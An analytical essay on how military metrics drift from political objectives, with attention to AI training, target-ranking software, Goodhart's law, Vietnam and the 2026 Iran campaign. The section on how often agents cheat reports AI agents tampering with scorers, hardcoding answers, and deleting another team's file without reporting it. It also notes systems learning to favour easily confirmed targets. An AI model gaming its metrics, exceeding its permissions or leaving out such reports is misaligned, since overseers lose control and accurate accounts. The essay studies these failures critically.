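# Keeping automated military metrics tied to political objectives

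## Military metrics, political objectives and what automation changes

A military metric is a number that a headquarters computes by a fixed rule and uses to steer, rank or reward its forces. Examples include the number of sorties flown, the number of enemy soldiers killed and the share of units fit for combat. A political objective is the condition a government uses force to bring about, such as a border that a neighbour no longer crosses or a settlement that holds after the troops have gone home. Nobody can measure such an objective directly, so armed forces use things they can count as proxies, or stand-ins, for it.

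A large force can hardly avoid using proxies for its objectives, and much of the time they serve well enough. They fail when someone raises the number without advancing the objective. Armies had this problem decades before computers ranked targets. But developers now train AI systems on such numbers, and staffs use those systems to sort options and allocate resources, so the problem can do damage faster and with fewer people watching.

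### From political objective to task

*Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual from ALSSA, the joint centre that writes common procedures for the US armed services, explains how to judge whether an operation is working. A commander and staff start from a military end state, the set of conditions that would count as success, and write objectives that fit within those of the headquarters above. For each objective, they name the effects they want, which are changes in people's behaviour or in the physical state of things, and then the tasks that should produce those effects. The chain of headquarters leads up to civilian leaders and the political objective, several levels above the officer who fills in the spreadsheet.

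Staff measure two parts of this chain, tasks and effects. A measure of performance gauges how well a force carried out a task. A measure of effectiveness belongs to an effect and tracks change in the situation by comparing observations over time. In ALSSA's example of an imaginary City A, friendly sorties against approved targets near the city are a measure of performance, while the number of enemy combat patrols there, or of improvised bombs on the main supply route, is a measure of effectiveness. Staff number each measure to show its place in the chain. For example, measure of performance 1.1.1.1 belongs to task 1.1.1, which serves effect 1.1, which serves objective 1.

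A perfect score on a task is weak evidence that the task had its intended effect. The force may have done the wrong task or done the right one badly, or the enemy may have found a way to counter it. According to ALSSA, good measures of effectiveness are also typically hard to choose, while good measures of performance are typically simple to choose.

Neither kind shows whether the effect advances the political objective. Enemy patrols near City A might drop because the enemy is beaten, has moved to City B, or has decided to wait for the foreigners to leave. Even a real and lasting drop helps only if insecurity in City A was preventing a settlement.

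One of ALSSA's worked examples shows how the original purpose can get lost as staff turn it into measures. A headquarters abroad wants to help a partner country build "professional and self-sustaining security institutions". Staff break that phrase into narrower statements, one of which is that the security forces are properly trained, and keep breaking those down until each leads to questions that observation can answer. The procedure is sound, and there is no obvious alternative for getting from a phrase to a number, but a headquarters could still end up with an exact count of soldiers who have finished a course and no idea whether the institutions would survive after it leaves.

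### The body count

Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, after serving as president of Ford, where his numerical methods had helped to rescue the failing company. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military has tried to measure progress in war, describes how he and his analysts applied the same methods to Vietnam. In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, which aimed to reach a "crossover point" after which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. That aim made enemy deaths the obvious thing to count, and the body count was the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

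Units reported their body counts to the US command, which welcomed large numbers because it wanted to see the crossover point getting closer. Many units could not confirm how many people they had killed, some deliberately inflated the figure, and some counted civilians. In effect, the metric rewarded units for reporting deaths, including civilian deaths and some that had not happened.

Mushen and Schroden trace the body count's deeper fault to a strategy that did not suit a war against insurgents, so honest counting would not have fixed it. HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam* summarizes the initial political goals as having more South Vietnamese living in secure areas and denying more of the country to the Communists. Killing more fighters did not necessarily advance either goal. The command also could not tell whether a quiet enemy was too weak to fight or was choosing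 to fight later. The HistoryNet piece reviews *No Sure Victory*, in which the army officer and historian Gregory Daddis distinguishes combat effectiveness, in the form of high counts and good kill ratios, from progress, in the form of territory under the South Vietnamese government's control. The reports had treated the two as the same. By the reported data, the United States could be winning the war militarily while Hanoi seemed to be winning it politically.

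The army had other numbers. It counted operations, ambushes and artillery shells, and its analysts scored thousands of villages every month through the Hamlet Evaluation System. By Daddis's account, the army was producing 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

In *Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 report for defence analysts from the US research organization CNA, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues class the body count as a measure of performance. Under the attrition strategy, though, the command read it as a measure of effectiveness, because a shrinking enemy was the effect it wanted. Both readings are defensible. Which one applies depends on the theory of how the war will end, and if that theory is wrong, a supposed measure of effectiveness only records work done.

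### Goodhart's law and its four causes

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that relationships in data broke down when the rules of the system changed. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have described the problem first, saw people exploiting the metrics used to judge them. Keith Hoskins later supplied the well-known wording, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) sorts the failures by four causes, which need different repairs.

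Convenient data is the most common of them. Organizations measure what is easy to collect, which is rarely what is important. The number of shells fired, for example, is available because somebody already needs it to order more.

The next cause is imperfect correlation, which operates even when nobody is gaming the metric. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but the tallest people alive are not the best players. A proxy that tracks its goal across the ordinary range tends to track it less well at the top, which is where anyone selecting for high scores will end up.

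Another error is to mistake correlation for cause. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. The class fills with pointless questions, and learning suffers. *The Evil Genie*, an article on metrics and AI by Hoecherl, a US Air Force major, gives a more serious example, a personnel score that drives the service's readiness ratings. The score divides the number of people in a unit by the number of posts it is authorized to fill. A unit with 80 people and 100 posts scores 80 per cent. Abolishing ten posts raises the score to about 89 per cent without adding any trained people. Hoecherl reports watching highly educated colleagues, whose job was to improve readiness at particular units, recommend blocking any growth in posts there so that the score could recover.

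The last source of failure is an incoherent goal. The people who choose a metric may want different things, or may not know what they want, which leaves no single goal for the metric to track. The same problem arises when the result that matters comes only after measurement has stopped. Wars are prone to both. In Vietnam, the American aim shifted from military victory to an honourable peace while the counting went on, and a government learns only years later whether a settlement holds. Better data cannot fix this. Manheim suggests structured discussion and compromise among the people who set the goal, and he thinks that using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

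### Where a number enters an automated system

A metric can enter an automated system at four points, the earliest of which is training. Developers score the system's outputs and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Where human judges would be too slow, a second trained model, called a reward model, does the scoring. If the score leaves something out, training gives the system no reason to account for it. After training, the metric remains only as a tendency in the finished system's behavior, so mistakes made at this stage are the hardest to find later.

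Ranking software scores every option, such as each of 400 possible targets, and sorts them by score. A human still makes the decision, but probably chooses from the top ten. If the formula gives no weight to a target's political meaning, the option that would have mattered most for a settlement may rank 200th and be passed over without anyone considering it.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and uses AI to pick out objects of military interest. Staff use it to nominate targets, match them with available weapons and pass the proposals on for a decision.

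Militaries can also use metrics to allocate surveillance hours, ammunition, spare parts and people. Ukraine, for instance, gives its drone units points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for equipment. Such a metric influences people as well as software. Units learn what earns them supplies, which revives the temptations of the body count.

The commander's dashboard selects nothing, but it does affect what a commander worries about. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has reviewed military decision-support systems, the software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action. It lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's output too readily, among the risks and warns that stress can make such biases worse. Gaps in sensor coverage and enemy deception can also skew the underlying data, CSET notes, and a tidy display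 does not show when this has happened.

The worst arrangement is to use a single metric throughout the system. Suppose a force trains its software to maximize targets destroyed, ranks strikes by the same count, sends ammunition to the units that score highest on it and displays the total on the commander's screen. Every part of the system will then indicate that the campaign is going well, but the matching results don't confirm this because they all rest on the same count.

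### What automation changes

People corrupted the body count as a metric without AI. Hoecherl's account of what automation changes begins with timing. Human staff rely heavily on the defaults they inherit, but they can reject a default when the situation calls for it and take the problem to someone senior. To automate a decision, someone has to define and quantify in advance exactly what the algorithm should optimize, so any judgement a good officer would have exercised on the day has to be built into the formula beforehand.

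Automation also makes search much faster, which can widen the gap between the chosen option's score and its true worth. Suppose that each score is the option's true worth plus an unrelated error, that both follow a bell curve with equal spread, and that the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a staff compares ten options, the top one will score, on average, about 15 points above the mean. Half of that lead is luck, so the option is truly about 8 points better than average. If software compares a thousand options, the top one will score about 32 points above the mean, with a true lead of about 16. The faster search finds a better option, but the score overstates that option's worth by about twice as much.

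Searching harder for ways to raise a score helps until the search reaches actions that raise the score without advancing the goal, such as abolishing posts to improve readiness. A tired staff might never think of such an action, but a program that tries everything will eventually find it and have no basis for rejecting it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a person, an organization or a system selects actions for their score.

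A scoring formula also has no tacit sense of what the exercise is for. An officer ranking bridges for attack by the traffic they carry might hesitate over one that the delegation to the ceasefire talks will need next week. The officer's instructions need not mention the delegation, because the officer knows what the war is about. A formula that scores only traffic cannot take the talks into account. Newer systems built on language models can at least discuss the purpose of a task, so the contrast is less stark than it was when Hoecherl wrote, but this does not guarantee that they will act on that purpose.

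CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and direct data are lacking. Physical laws can be used to predict whether a bomb will collapse a bridge, but not whether losing the bridge will lead anyone to negotiate. This is a problem because software is most reliable near the bottom of the chain from task to political objective, and the reason for fighting is at the top.

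Finally, automation can repeat the same error everywhere at once. In Vietnam, units counted in different ways, which made the totals unreliable but also let someone compare two units and suspect a problem. When a hundred headquarters make unrelated errors of similar size, the typical error in their average is a tenth as large as in any single report. If all hundred run the same model with the same flaw, averaging does not reduce the resulting error, and comparing headquarters does not reveal it. Hoecherl adds that automation leaves fewer people to check whether the measure is any good.

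Automation also has advantages. Software does not inflate a count to please a general, and people can inspect a written formula in a way they cannot inspect a colonel's instincts. A force that finds a flaw in a shared model can correct it everywhere at once. But these advantages depend on somebody looking for flaws.

### How often current agents cheat

None of this would worry a commander much if modern AI systems reliably did what their users meant. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tested 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,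 2026), which reports on the same tests.

Cheating here covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, told to free space in a storage area shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It had freed the space as instructed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes similar conduct in capability tests, where models have tried to break into the test software to find the scoring function or have written known answers straight into their programs. The institute uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive, and it expects more capable models to be able to find ways to cheat that nobody foresaw.

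So the problem persists, and its rate varies widely between models, with the highest nearly eighty times the lowest. Models in one company's current range can also differ considerably. Gray Swan reports 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A defence ministry that replaces the model in a planning tool may therefore change this rate by a large factor without changing its own instructions. The low rates are somewhat encouraging, though 0.8 per cent is still eight runs in every thousand.

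The results do not carry over directly to war, because these were everyday tasks with no enemy trying to mislead the agent. The 0.8 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for a targeting cell. The results also do not address the other half of the problem, a badly chosen objective. An agent that never cheated would still pursue the body count if that were the objective it was given.

### Five remedies

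A force has five remedies, all of which depend on civilian leaders first saying what they want the fighting to achieve. It can judge progress by several indicators instead of one. It can change and re-weight those indicators over time and withhold some of them, so that nobody has a fixed number to aim at. It can limit how hard a system pursues any single indicator. It can give the job of judging progress to an independent assessment cell that does not answer to the commander of the campaign. And it can assign a red team to argue against the prevailing view and look for ways in which the numbers mislead.

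In the CNA report, Stumborg and colleagues advise analysts to measure all the relevant characteristics of a system, not just a representative few, and to randomize the measures over time. They recommend collecting data secretly or after the event, using data from outside the organization being measured, and wargaming or red-teaming a measure before relying on it. They also advise analysts to prefer measures of effectiveness wherever practicable, generate new data scientifically instead of using what already exists, help customers settle on definitions that are hard to manipulate, and avoid data that people have manipulated or easily could.

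Stumborg and colleagues have a second list of recommendations for organizations that employ analysts. They recommend that these organizations return to measuring directly in the field, work on the questions that need answers and not only those for which data exist, and share methods that work. They also recommend training people in Goodhart's law and in both kinds of measure, and checking for the law's effects in every peer review and finished product. Neither list includes advice on limiting how hard a person or a machine may pursue a measure. Stumborg and colleagues expect resistance to their advice because the extra work falls on busy project managers now, while the harm it prevents lies in the future and may go unrecognized. They therefore want the checks built into a process that organizations already have to carry out, such as peer review.

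## Setting the political objective that the metrics serve

Before staff choose any indicators, civilian leaders have to set a terminal objective, meaning one they want for its own sake. Sinking an enemy's navy is hardly ever a terminal objective, because a government does it so that merchant ships can pass or so that the enemy will accept terms.

Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026) judges this year's US campaign against Iran by the principles of Carl von Clausewitz, the 19th-century Prussian theorist of war. It argues that leaders must describe the change they want in the enemy's behaviour and the state of affairs they want afterwards before they choose targets. According to US Air Force doctrine, quoted in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, objectives should be "clear, decisive, measurable, and attainable". Political objectives are hard to measure, so a more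 realistic test is whether two honest people with the same facts would agree that the objective has been met.

Staff and software can both work from a statement of the political objective only if it includes an end condition, limits that nobody may trade away, and conditions for stopping. It also needs rules for who may change these terms and for what happens when the statement doesn't cover a situation or contains a contradiction.

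### A worked example

Suppose that a militia in a neighbouring country has been shelling border towns, that 60,000 people have fled, and that the prime minister tells the army to "restore security in the north". The staff could reasonably take this as an order to destroy rocket launchers, and a program could then rank targets by launchers destroyed per sortie. Ministers might write this instead:

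| Part of the statement | What ministers write |
|---|---|
| End condition | Residents of the border districts can live at home, and the neighbour's government enforces a ban on armed groups within 20 kilometres of the border. Both hold for a year after our troops leave its territory. |
| Limits | No attack on the dam or the water supply it feeds. No action likely to bring the neighbour's ally into the war. The main border crossing stays open to civilians. |
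| Conditions for stopping | Strikes stop when the neighbour signs the ban and starts moving the militia back. They also stop after 60 days unless the cabinet votes to continue. |
| Who may change it | The cabinet, in writing and with a date. The defence minister may tighten a limit but not loosen one. |
| Silence or conflict | The software takes the affected options out of the ranking and refers the question to a named official. Until she answers, forces may defend themselves but start nothing they cannot undo. |

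The end condition does not mention launchers, so destroying most of them does not make the campaign a success if the residents are still too afraid to return. The campaign may have succeeded, however, if the residents go home under an agreement that leaves half the launchers intact.

An automated ranking has to treat limits differently from aims. If the formula subtracts 50 points for damaging a dam, an option that does so will still rank first when it leads its rivals by 51 points before the penalty. A limit that ministers refuse to trade away has to work as a filter, removing any option that breaches it before scoring starts.

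Few options are certain to stay within a limit, though, so ministers also have to say how much risk of breaching it they accept. A 1 per cent chance of drawing in the neighbour's ally may seem tolerable for one strike, but over a hundred strikes, if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one draws the ally in is about 63 per cent. Ministers therefore have to set the accepted risk for the whole campaign, and planners have to deduct each strike's risk from it as they go.

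Stopping conditions also help in bargaining. Just Security points out that force gives a government leverage only if the enemy knows what would make the force stop. A government that has not settled its terms cannot offer them when it is strongest. The 60-day vote keeps a campaign that is neither succeeding nor failing from continuing by default.

Each change to the statement of the political objective needs a date because a new end condition makes old rankings obsolete. Every recommendation should identify the version of the statement it was based on, so that nobody compares last month's scores with this month's as if they were based on the same objective.

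Failures in training show most clearly why the last row is needed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm and its overseers inadvertently rewarded confirmation. Another system, rewarded for advice that fits existing doctrine, might do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Either system could keep producing neat rankings in situations for which nobody had written instructions. A written default sends such cases to a person if someone or something recognizes them. Software will sometimes miss them, so staff need the authority to declare a gap in the instructions themselves.

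### How far civilians should reach into the numbers

Scholars have long disagreed about how much civilians should do beyond setting the aim. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should decide the ends and leave officers to pursue them within their own professional sphere. He called this objective control, and he expected officers secure in that sphere to stay out of politics and obey. On his view, ministers would write the statement of the political objective and the military staff would choose the metrics.

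A metric can contain a political choice even if the officer who wrote it did not overstep their authority. For example, a formula that ranks bridges by traffic alone gives no weight to returning refugees, and ministers would probably want to make that decision themselves.

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) is a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all crossed Huntington's boundary. They questioned their generals constantly, often about details, and kept the final say. Cohen calls this an unequal dialogue. A minister who follows their example might ask whether a rising line on a chart would look much the same if the war were going badly, in which case it is not evidence of success.

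Cohen's four leaders all won, so his book cannot show how often leaders with the same habits lose. McNamara is also an awkward case for him, since few defence secretaries have asked for more numbers than he did. Cohen answers that the civilians who ran the Vietnam war fussed over details without pressing the generals on whether their strategy could work, which seems fair, at least about the body count.

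Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control as a problem between an employer and an employee. The civilian is the principal, and the military is an agent that knows more about the work than the principal. The agent can do the job as the civilian wants or can "shirk", which for Feaver includes working hard at its own preferred version of the job. Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, since monitoring uses up time and goodwill, and officers weigh the chance of being caught and punished. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong. Commanders who think the aim is foolish may say so, but may not covertly replace it with one they think is better.

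Metrics let principals monitor agents with little effort, so principals like them, and agents learn to work on whatever the metrics cover. Software adds a second agent below the first. A ministry cannot punish a ranking program, so it can control the program only through monitoring and through what it specified at the start. Of the three accounts, Feaver's fits automated metrics best, but it assumes that the principal knows what he wants.

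### Iran: the stated aims

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening hours. On 2 March President Trump gave four aims for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury: to destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to make them, destroy its navy, stop it from arming and directing armed groups abroad, and ensure that it never obtains a nuclear weapon.

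A month later, the White House published *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026), a collection of about thirty statements by officials, meant to show that the aims had stayed the same. Most of the statements mention missiles and the navy, but they do not give a single list of aims. On 2 March, the day that Trump gave four aims, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave two: short-range missiles and the navy. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the primary objective was to prevent a nuclear bomb and that whatever happened to the regime was incidental. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed three military objectives, which did not include nuclear weapons or armed groups abroad. By 30 March Rubio also had four aims, but they were the air force, the navy, missile launchers and arms factories,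 and the nuclear aim had become the reason for pursuing them.

People can discuss a war without settling such differences, but a program that weights targets needs a single list of objectives, and the choice of list changes the ranking. Striking an aircraft hangar directly serves an objective in Rubio's version of 30 March but not in Trump's, while striking a depot that supplies a militia abroad serves one in Trump's version but not in Rubio's. The two aims that some officials left out concerned Iran's future conduct, and so came closest to an end condition.

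On 13 March, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said the administration defined success as reaching the military objectives it had laid out. Under that definition, the counts could never show a gap between military progress and political success.

There was a serious argument for narrow aims, which are easier to check and harder to inflate. In remarks carried by the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Hegseth called American ambitions realistic and "not utopian", and said that clear goals would keep the operation from becoming another Iraq or Afghanistan. But the aims left open how the war would end if Iran lost its ships and kept fighting. Kyiv Post's *Trump Lays Out ‘Clear’ Aims for Iran Strikes* noted at the time that Trump had not said what success in Tehran would look like once the bombing stopped.

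### Iran: the counts and the verdicts

Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April. By then US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), and Hegseth said they had achieved "every single objective". Caine said more narrowly that the force had achieved the military objectives "as defined by the president", Defense One (2026) reported.

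The number of targets struck measures only performance. The department's figures for ships sunk (150, or more than 90 per cent of the regular fleet) and air defence systems destroyed (about 80 per cent) come closer to measuring effects, and they bear on the aims officials had stated. The department gives no figure for Iran's support of armed groups abroad. For the nuclear aim, it reports that forces hit 80 per cent of the nuclear industrial base, which indicates little about the uranium Iran had already enriched.

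Outside analysts also found real military progress. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, traces a steep fall in Iranian missile and drone launches after the first four days, and concludes that every day of bombing furthered the administration's goals of reducing Iran's nuclear, missile and naval capabilities. It offers several explanations for the fall: the strikes had destroyed launchers and stocks, they may have disrupted command, and Iran may have been rationing what it had left. Rationing would be much less reassuring than destruction, and analysts cannot separate these explanations using the launch count alone. The remaining launches also continued to damage energy facilities. Nearly 70 per cent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting had been heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for particular oil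 sites.

One month into the war, a White House official told Axios that the military was "meeting or surpassing all of its benchmarks" and that Iran's drone attacks had dropped by 90 per cent (*Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran*). By then Iran had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, and Trump was considering a ground operation to seize Iran's enriched uranium. Axios concluded that the military had done what it was asked to do, but that the administration had yet to say what winning would look like.

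The political results since then have been poor. The April ceasefire left control of the strait in dispute. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, which lasted about three weeks before Iran began attacking merchant ships again. By 12 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over, although The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that talks would continue. The United States blockaded Iran's ports, and Iran attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Qatar. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts by August, which had paused the fighting but produced no lasting agreement.

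On 7 December the talks were still stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides continued to exchange strikes, though the fighting had not returned to its early intensity. Between 4 and 6 December, a British monitoring office logged six incidents involving tankers and classed five of them as attacks. Iran has seven conditions for reopening the strait, and its top security official called them non-negotiable in CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

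US officials have since moved on to counting ships. US Central Command says that the blockade has redirected 163 vessels and that its forces have guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out of the Gulf. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that Trump called it "the best Blockade in Naval history" on 3 December. The number of ships guided out is the better indicator, because the United States wants passage for its own sake, or nearly so. That total still needs to be compared with traffic before the war, when the strait was open and ships did not need escorts.

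Just Security judges the campaign a limited military success in the service of a strategic failure, mainly because its aims kept changing. Trump began by urging Iranians to take over their government, the administration then settled on the four aims, and it later added the reopening of the strait. The nuclear aim shrank from eliminating Iran's capability to reaching an agreement that would constrain it. Just Security had the benefit of hindsight, since it published after the ceasefire had collapsed, but Kyiv Post had noted the missing end condition early in the bombing. In the campaign's favour, Iran's losses are large, and Caine expects its surface fleet to take years to rebuild. Supporters and critics are to some extent judging different things, because the military achieved much of its list of aims, but the list did not include a way to end the war.

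A written statement might have helped most with the Strait of Hormuz. The United States already had free passage in February, so nobody listed it as an aim. A list of aims leaves out what a government already has and assumes it will keep. A limit that protected shipping would have given reason to track traffic through the strait from the first day, and to ask what Iran could still do with the half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats that survived, although it would not have shown how to keep the strait open.

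### Leaders who blur their aims, and leaders who sell

Vague political guidance long predates this war. *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment* (Zvijac, 2012), a paper for CNA, collects examples from two decades. During the Libyan intervention of 2011, commanders could not tell whether Washington wanted regime change or only to protect civilians. The UN resolutions allowed for protecting civilians, an arms embargo and a no-fly zone, and each of these tasks called for different forces and measures of success. In Somalia in the early 1990s, a mission to get food to starving people ended in a failed attack on a warlord. Reviews of such operations usually recommend clearer guidance next time, but Zvijac thinks it is unreasonable to expect it.

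Leaders often have good reasons to be vague about their aims. An ambiguous aim can hold a coalition together, and a government that announces the least it would accept is unlikely to be offered more. These are stronger reasons for keeping a written statement of the objective secret and easy to amend than for not having one. Politicians can write down conditions during a war, as the US Congress did with its 2007 benchmarks for Iraq.

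In a 2014 thesis on Vietnam, the first Gulf War and Afghanistan, Kristian Knus Larsen argues that politicians and commanders have used performance measurements as a substitute for victory. Politicians used them to show the media and the public that a war was going well. Commanders used them to improve operations, but also to keep politicians from interfering. Feaver's theory would predict much the same behaviour from an agent who knows more than its principal. If both sides get what they need from a metric, neither has much reason to ask whether it tracks the political objective.

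The White House's collection of quotations and the praise for the blockade fit Larsen's pattern, although that does not prove a motive. Writing down the objective gives legislators and assessors a dated text to compare with the figures, but it will not stop a government from advertising the figures it likes best. A government can also defeat the purpose of a written objective by stating a number instead of a condition, as Ukraine's did with its monthly goal for Russian casualties.

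### Steering without a fixed end state

Zvijac proposes guiding a military operation by whether conditions are becoming more favourable, rather than by a fixed end state. He compares an operation to evolution, in which an organism has no destination and only needs to fit its surroundings well enough to thrive. Assessors would ask whether the force understands the situation better than it did, and whether it has more options and the enemy fewer. They would advise the commander on the next step instead of trying to report the remaining distance to a goal.

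He applies this to piracy off Somalia, arguing that counts of attacks, interceptions and prosecutions do little to help a commander decide where to put ships. He considers it more useful to know whether the area where pirates can operate is shrinking, whether they have had to adopt less effective tactics, and whether they now depend on mother ships, which add to their costs.

The method suits piracy, where the navies broadly agree on what counts as better and no one expects a treaty with the pirates. Iran is a harder test. For 38 days most of Zvijac's signs would have looked excellent, with American aircraft dominating the sky and most of Iran's fleet sunk. Yet Iran had found that it could close the strait, an option that mattered more than the ones it had lost. Just Security's article on airpower explains that closing the strait depends less on Iran's military capacity than on a credible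 threat to shipping, and that bombing removes capacity more easily than it removes a threat. Assessors would have missed this if they had tracked only Iran's weapons, but by tracking all of its options they could have seen it earlier than a tally of targets would have allowed.

Zvijac himself worries that a series of short steps might wander off course, that commanders might overcorrect, and that a focus on symptoms might leave the causes unaddressed. He also leans towards measures of performance because effects are hard to determine, whereas Stumborg and colleagues advise the opposite. Performance measures may be enough for next week's decisions if past operations have shown that the activity works, but over a year they have the same weakness as the body count.

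Automation makes the proposal riskier. The goal of "more options for us and fewer for the enemy" can never be fully met, so a program that ranks actions by it will always have another action to recommend, even when the enemy would accept good terms. Zvijac's method is safer when used within a written statement of the political objective than as a replacement for one. Ministers could describe a range of acceptable outcomes and let the staff work towards it step by step, while the limits and the conditions for stopping stay fixed until the cabinet changes them.

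### What the rules cover

The main American policy on autonomy in war, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems. They say policymakers have given these systems little attention on the flawed assumption that human judgement is preserved as long as a human makes the decision.

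In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would close much of the gap.

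Congress is working on the same gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House proposal would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's version would put the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Neither proposal, as reported, would require anyone to write down the political objective that a system's scores are supposed to serve.

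Diplomacy has also focused on who decides. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported his remarks, found no such agreement in the written statements. Even a binding agreement of this kind would allow a human to approve every strike on a list that software had ranked by the wrong metric.

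Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems. Their proposal would make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, require operators to review every such target, and require the system to keep readable records of its reasoning. These measures would help investigators learn why a system recommended a strike. The memo also calls for tests of how faithfully a system follows its operators' intent in realistic conditions, including under time pressure. Somebody must state that intent before the tests can begin.

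## Choosing several indicators instead of one

Once ministers have written down the political objective, staff have to decide what to count. Leaders use a metric to learn about the war, but it also gives the force a reason to prefer some actions to others. In the mathematical model in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), a metric can serve one of these functions perfectly and fail completely at the other.

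### Information and incentives

The model has a principal, the political and military leadership in the capital, and an agent, the force in the field. The agent sees the state of the war and decides how to act. The principal sees only a metric, not the state of the war, the agent's actions, or the value those actions produce. Most economic models of this kind focus on agents who make too little effort. Blanken and Lepore assume that soldiers make their full effort, so the only question is where they direct it. Misdirected effort is close to what Feaver means by shirking.

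An aligned agent understands what the principal wants and pursues it whatever the metric. Another may maximize the metric because it cannot tell what would serve the real aim or has no reason of its own to care. A tiny reward, such as a medal or a better posting, is enough to steer such an agent.

In Blanken and Lepore's example, the enemy is either weak or strong. A direct attack works better against a weak enemy, and an indirect attack works better against a strong one.

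| Enemy | Attack | True value | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the model, a force that maximizes metric A always chooses the right attack but always scores 1, so leaders cannot tell a war worth 20 from one worth 5. Because they stop fighting only when certain that the value has reached 10, metric A can prolong a war that the force has already won. A force that maximizes metric B always chooses the wrong attack, but it scores 1 against a weak enemy and 2 against a strong one, so leaders who understand this can infer the enemy's strength from the score.

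Better information and better incentives both take money and attention. Leaders who are sure that their force is aligned should spend only on information. If the force is actually maximizing the metric but leaders are unsure of this, they spend too much on information and too little on incentives. Blanken and Lepore illustrate the contrast between the two kinds of force with American conscripts, who went home from the Second World War when it was won but went home from Vietnam after a year regardless of the outcome. Career officers in Vietnam also needed good numbers to be promoted. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. The Second World War is also an easy case because destroying the enemy's forces was close to the actual aim.

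### Why leaders think they are winning

Suppose a force can split ten units of effort between strikes, *s*, and protecting civilians, *p*. Let *x* stand for everything in the war that the force does not control. The true value of the campaign is *x* + *p*, but the leaders' metric is *x* + *s*. With an even split, the two are equal. Moving all the effort to strikes raises the metric by 5 and lowers the true value by 5, so the metric overstates the true value by 10.

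Suppose the metric reads 14. If the force maximizes the metric, it has put all ten units into strikes, so *x* is 4 and the true value is 4. If the force is aligned, it has put all ten into protection, so *x* is 14 and the true value is 24. Leaders who think the two cases equally likely will expect a true value of 14, even if the force is maximizing the metric and the true value is 4. Leaders who give the aligned case only a 10 per cent chance will still expect 6.

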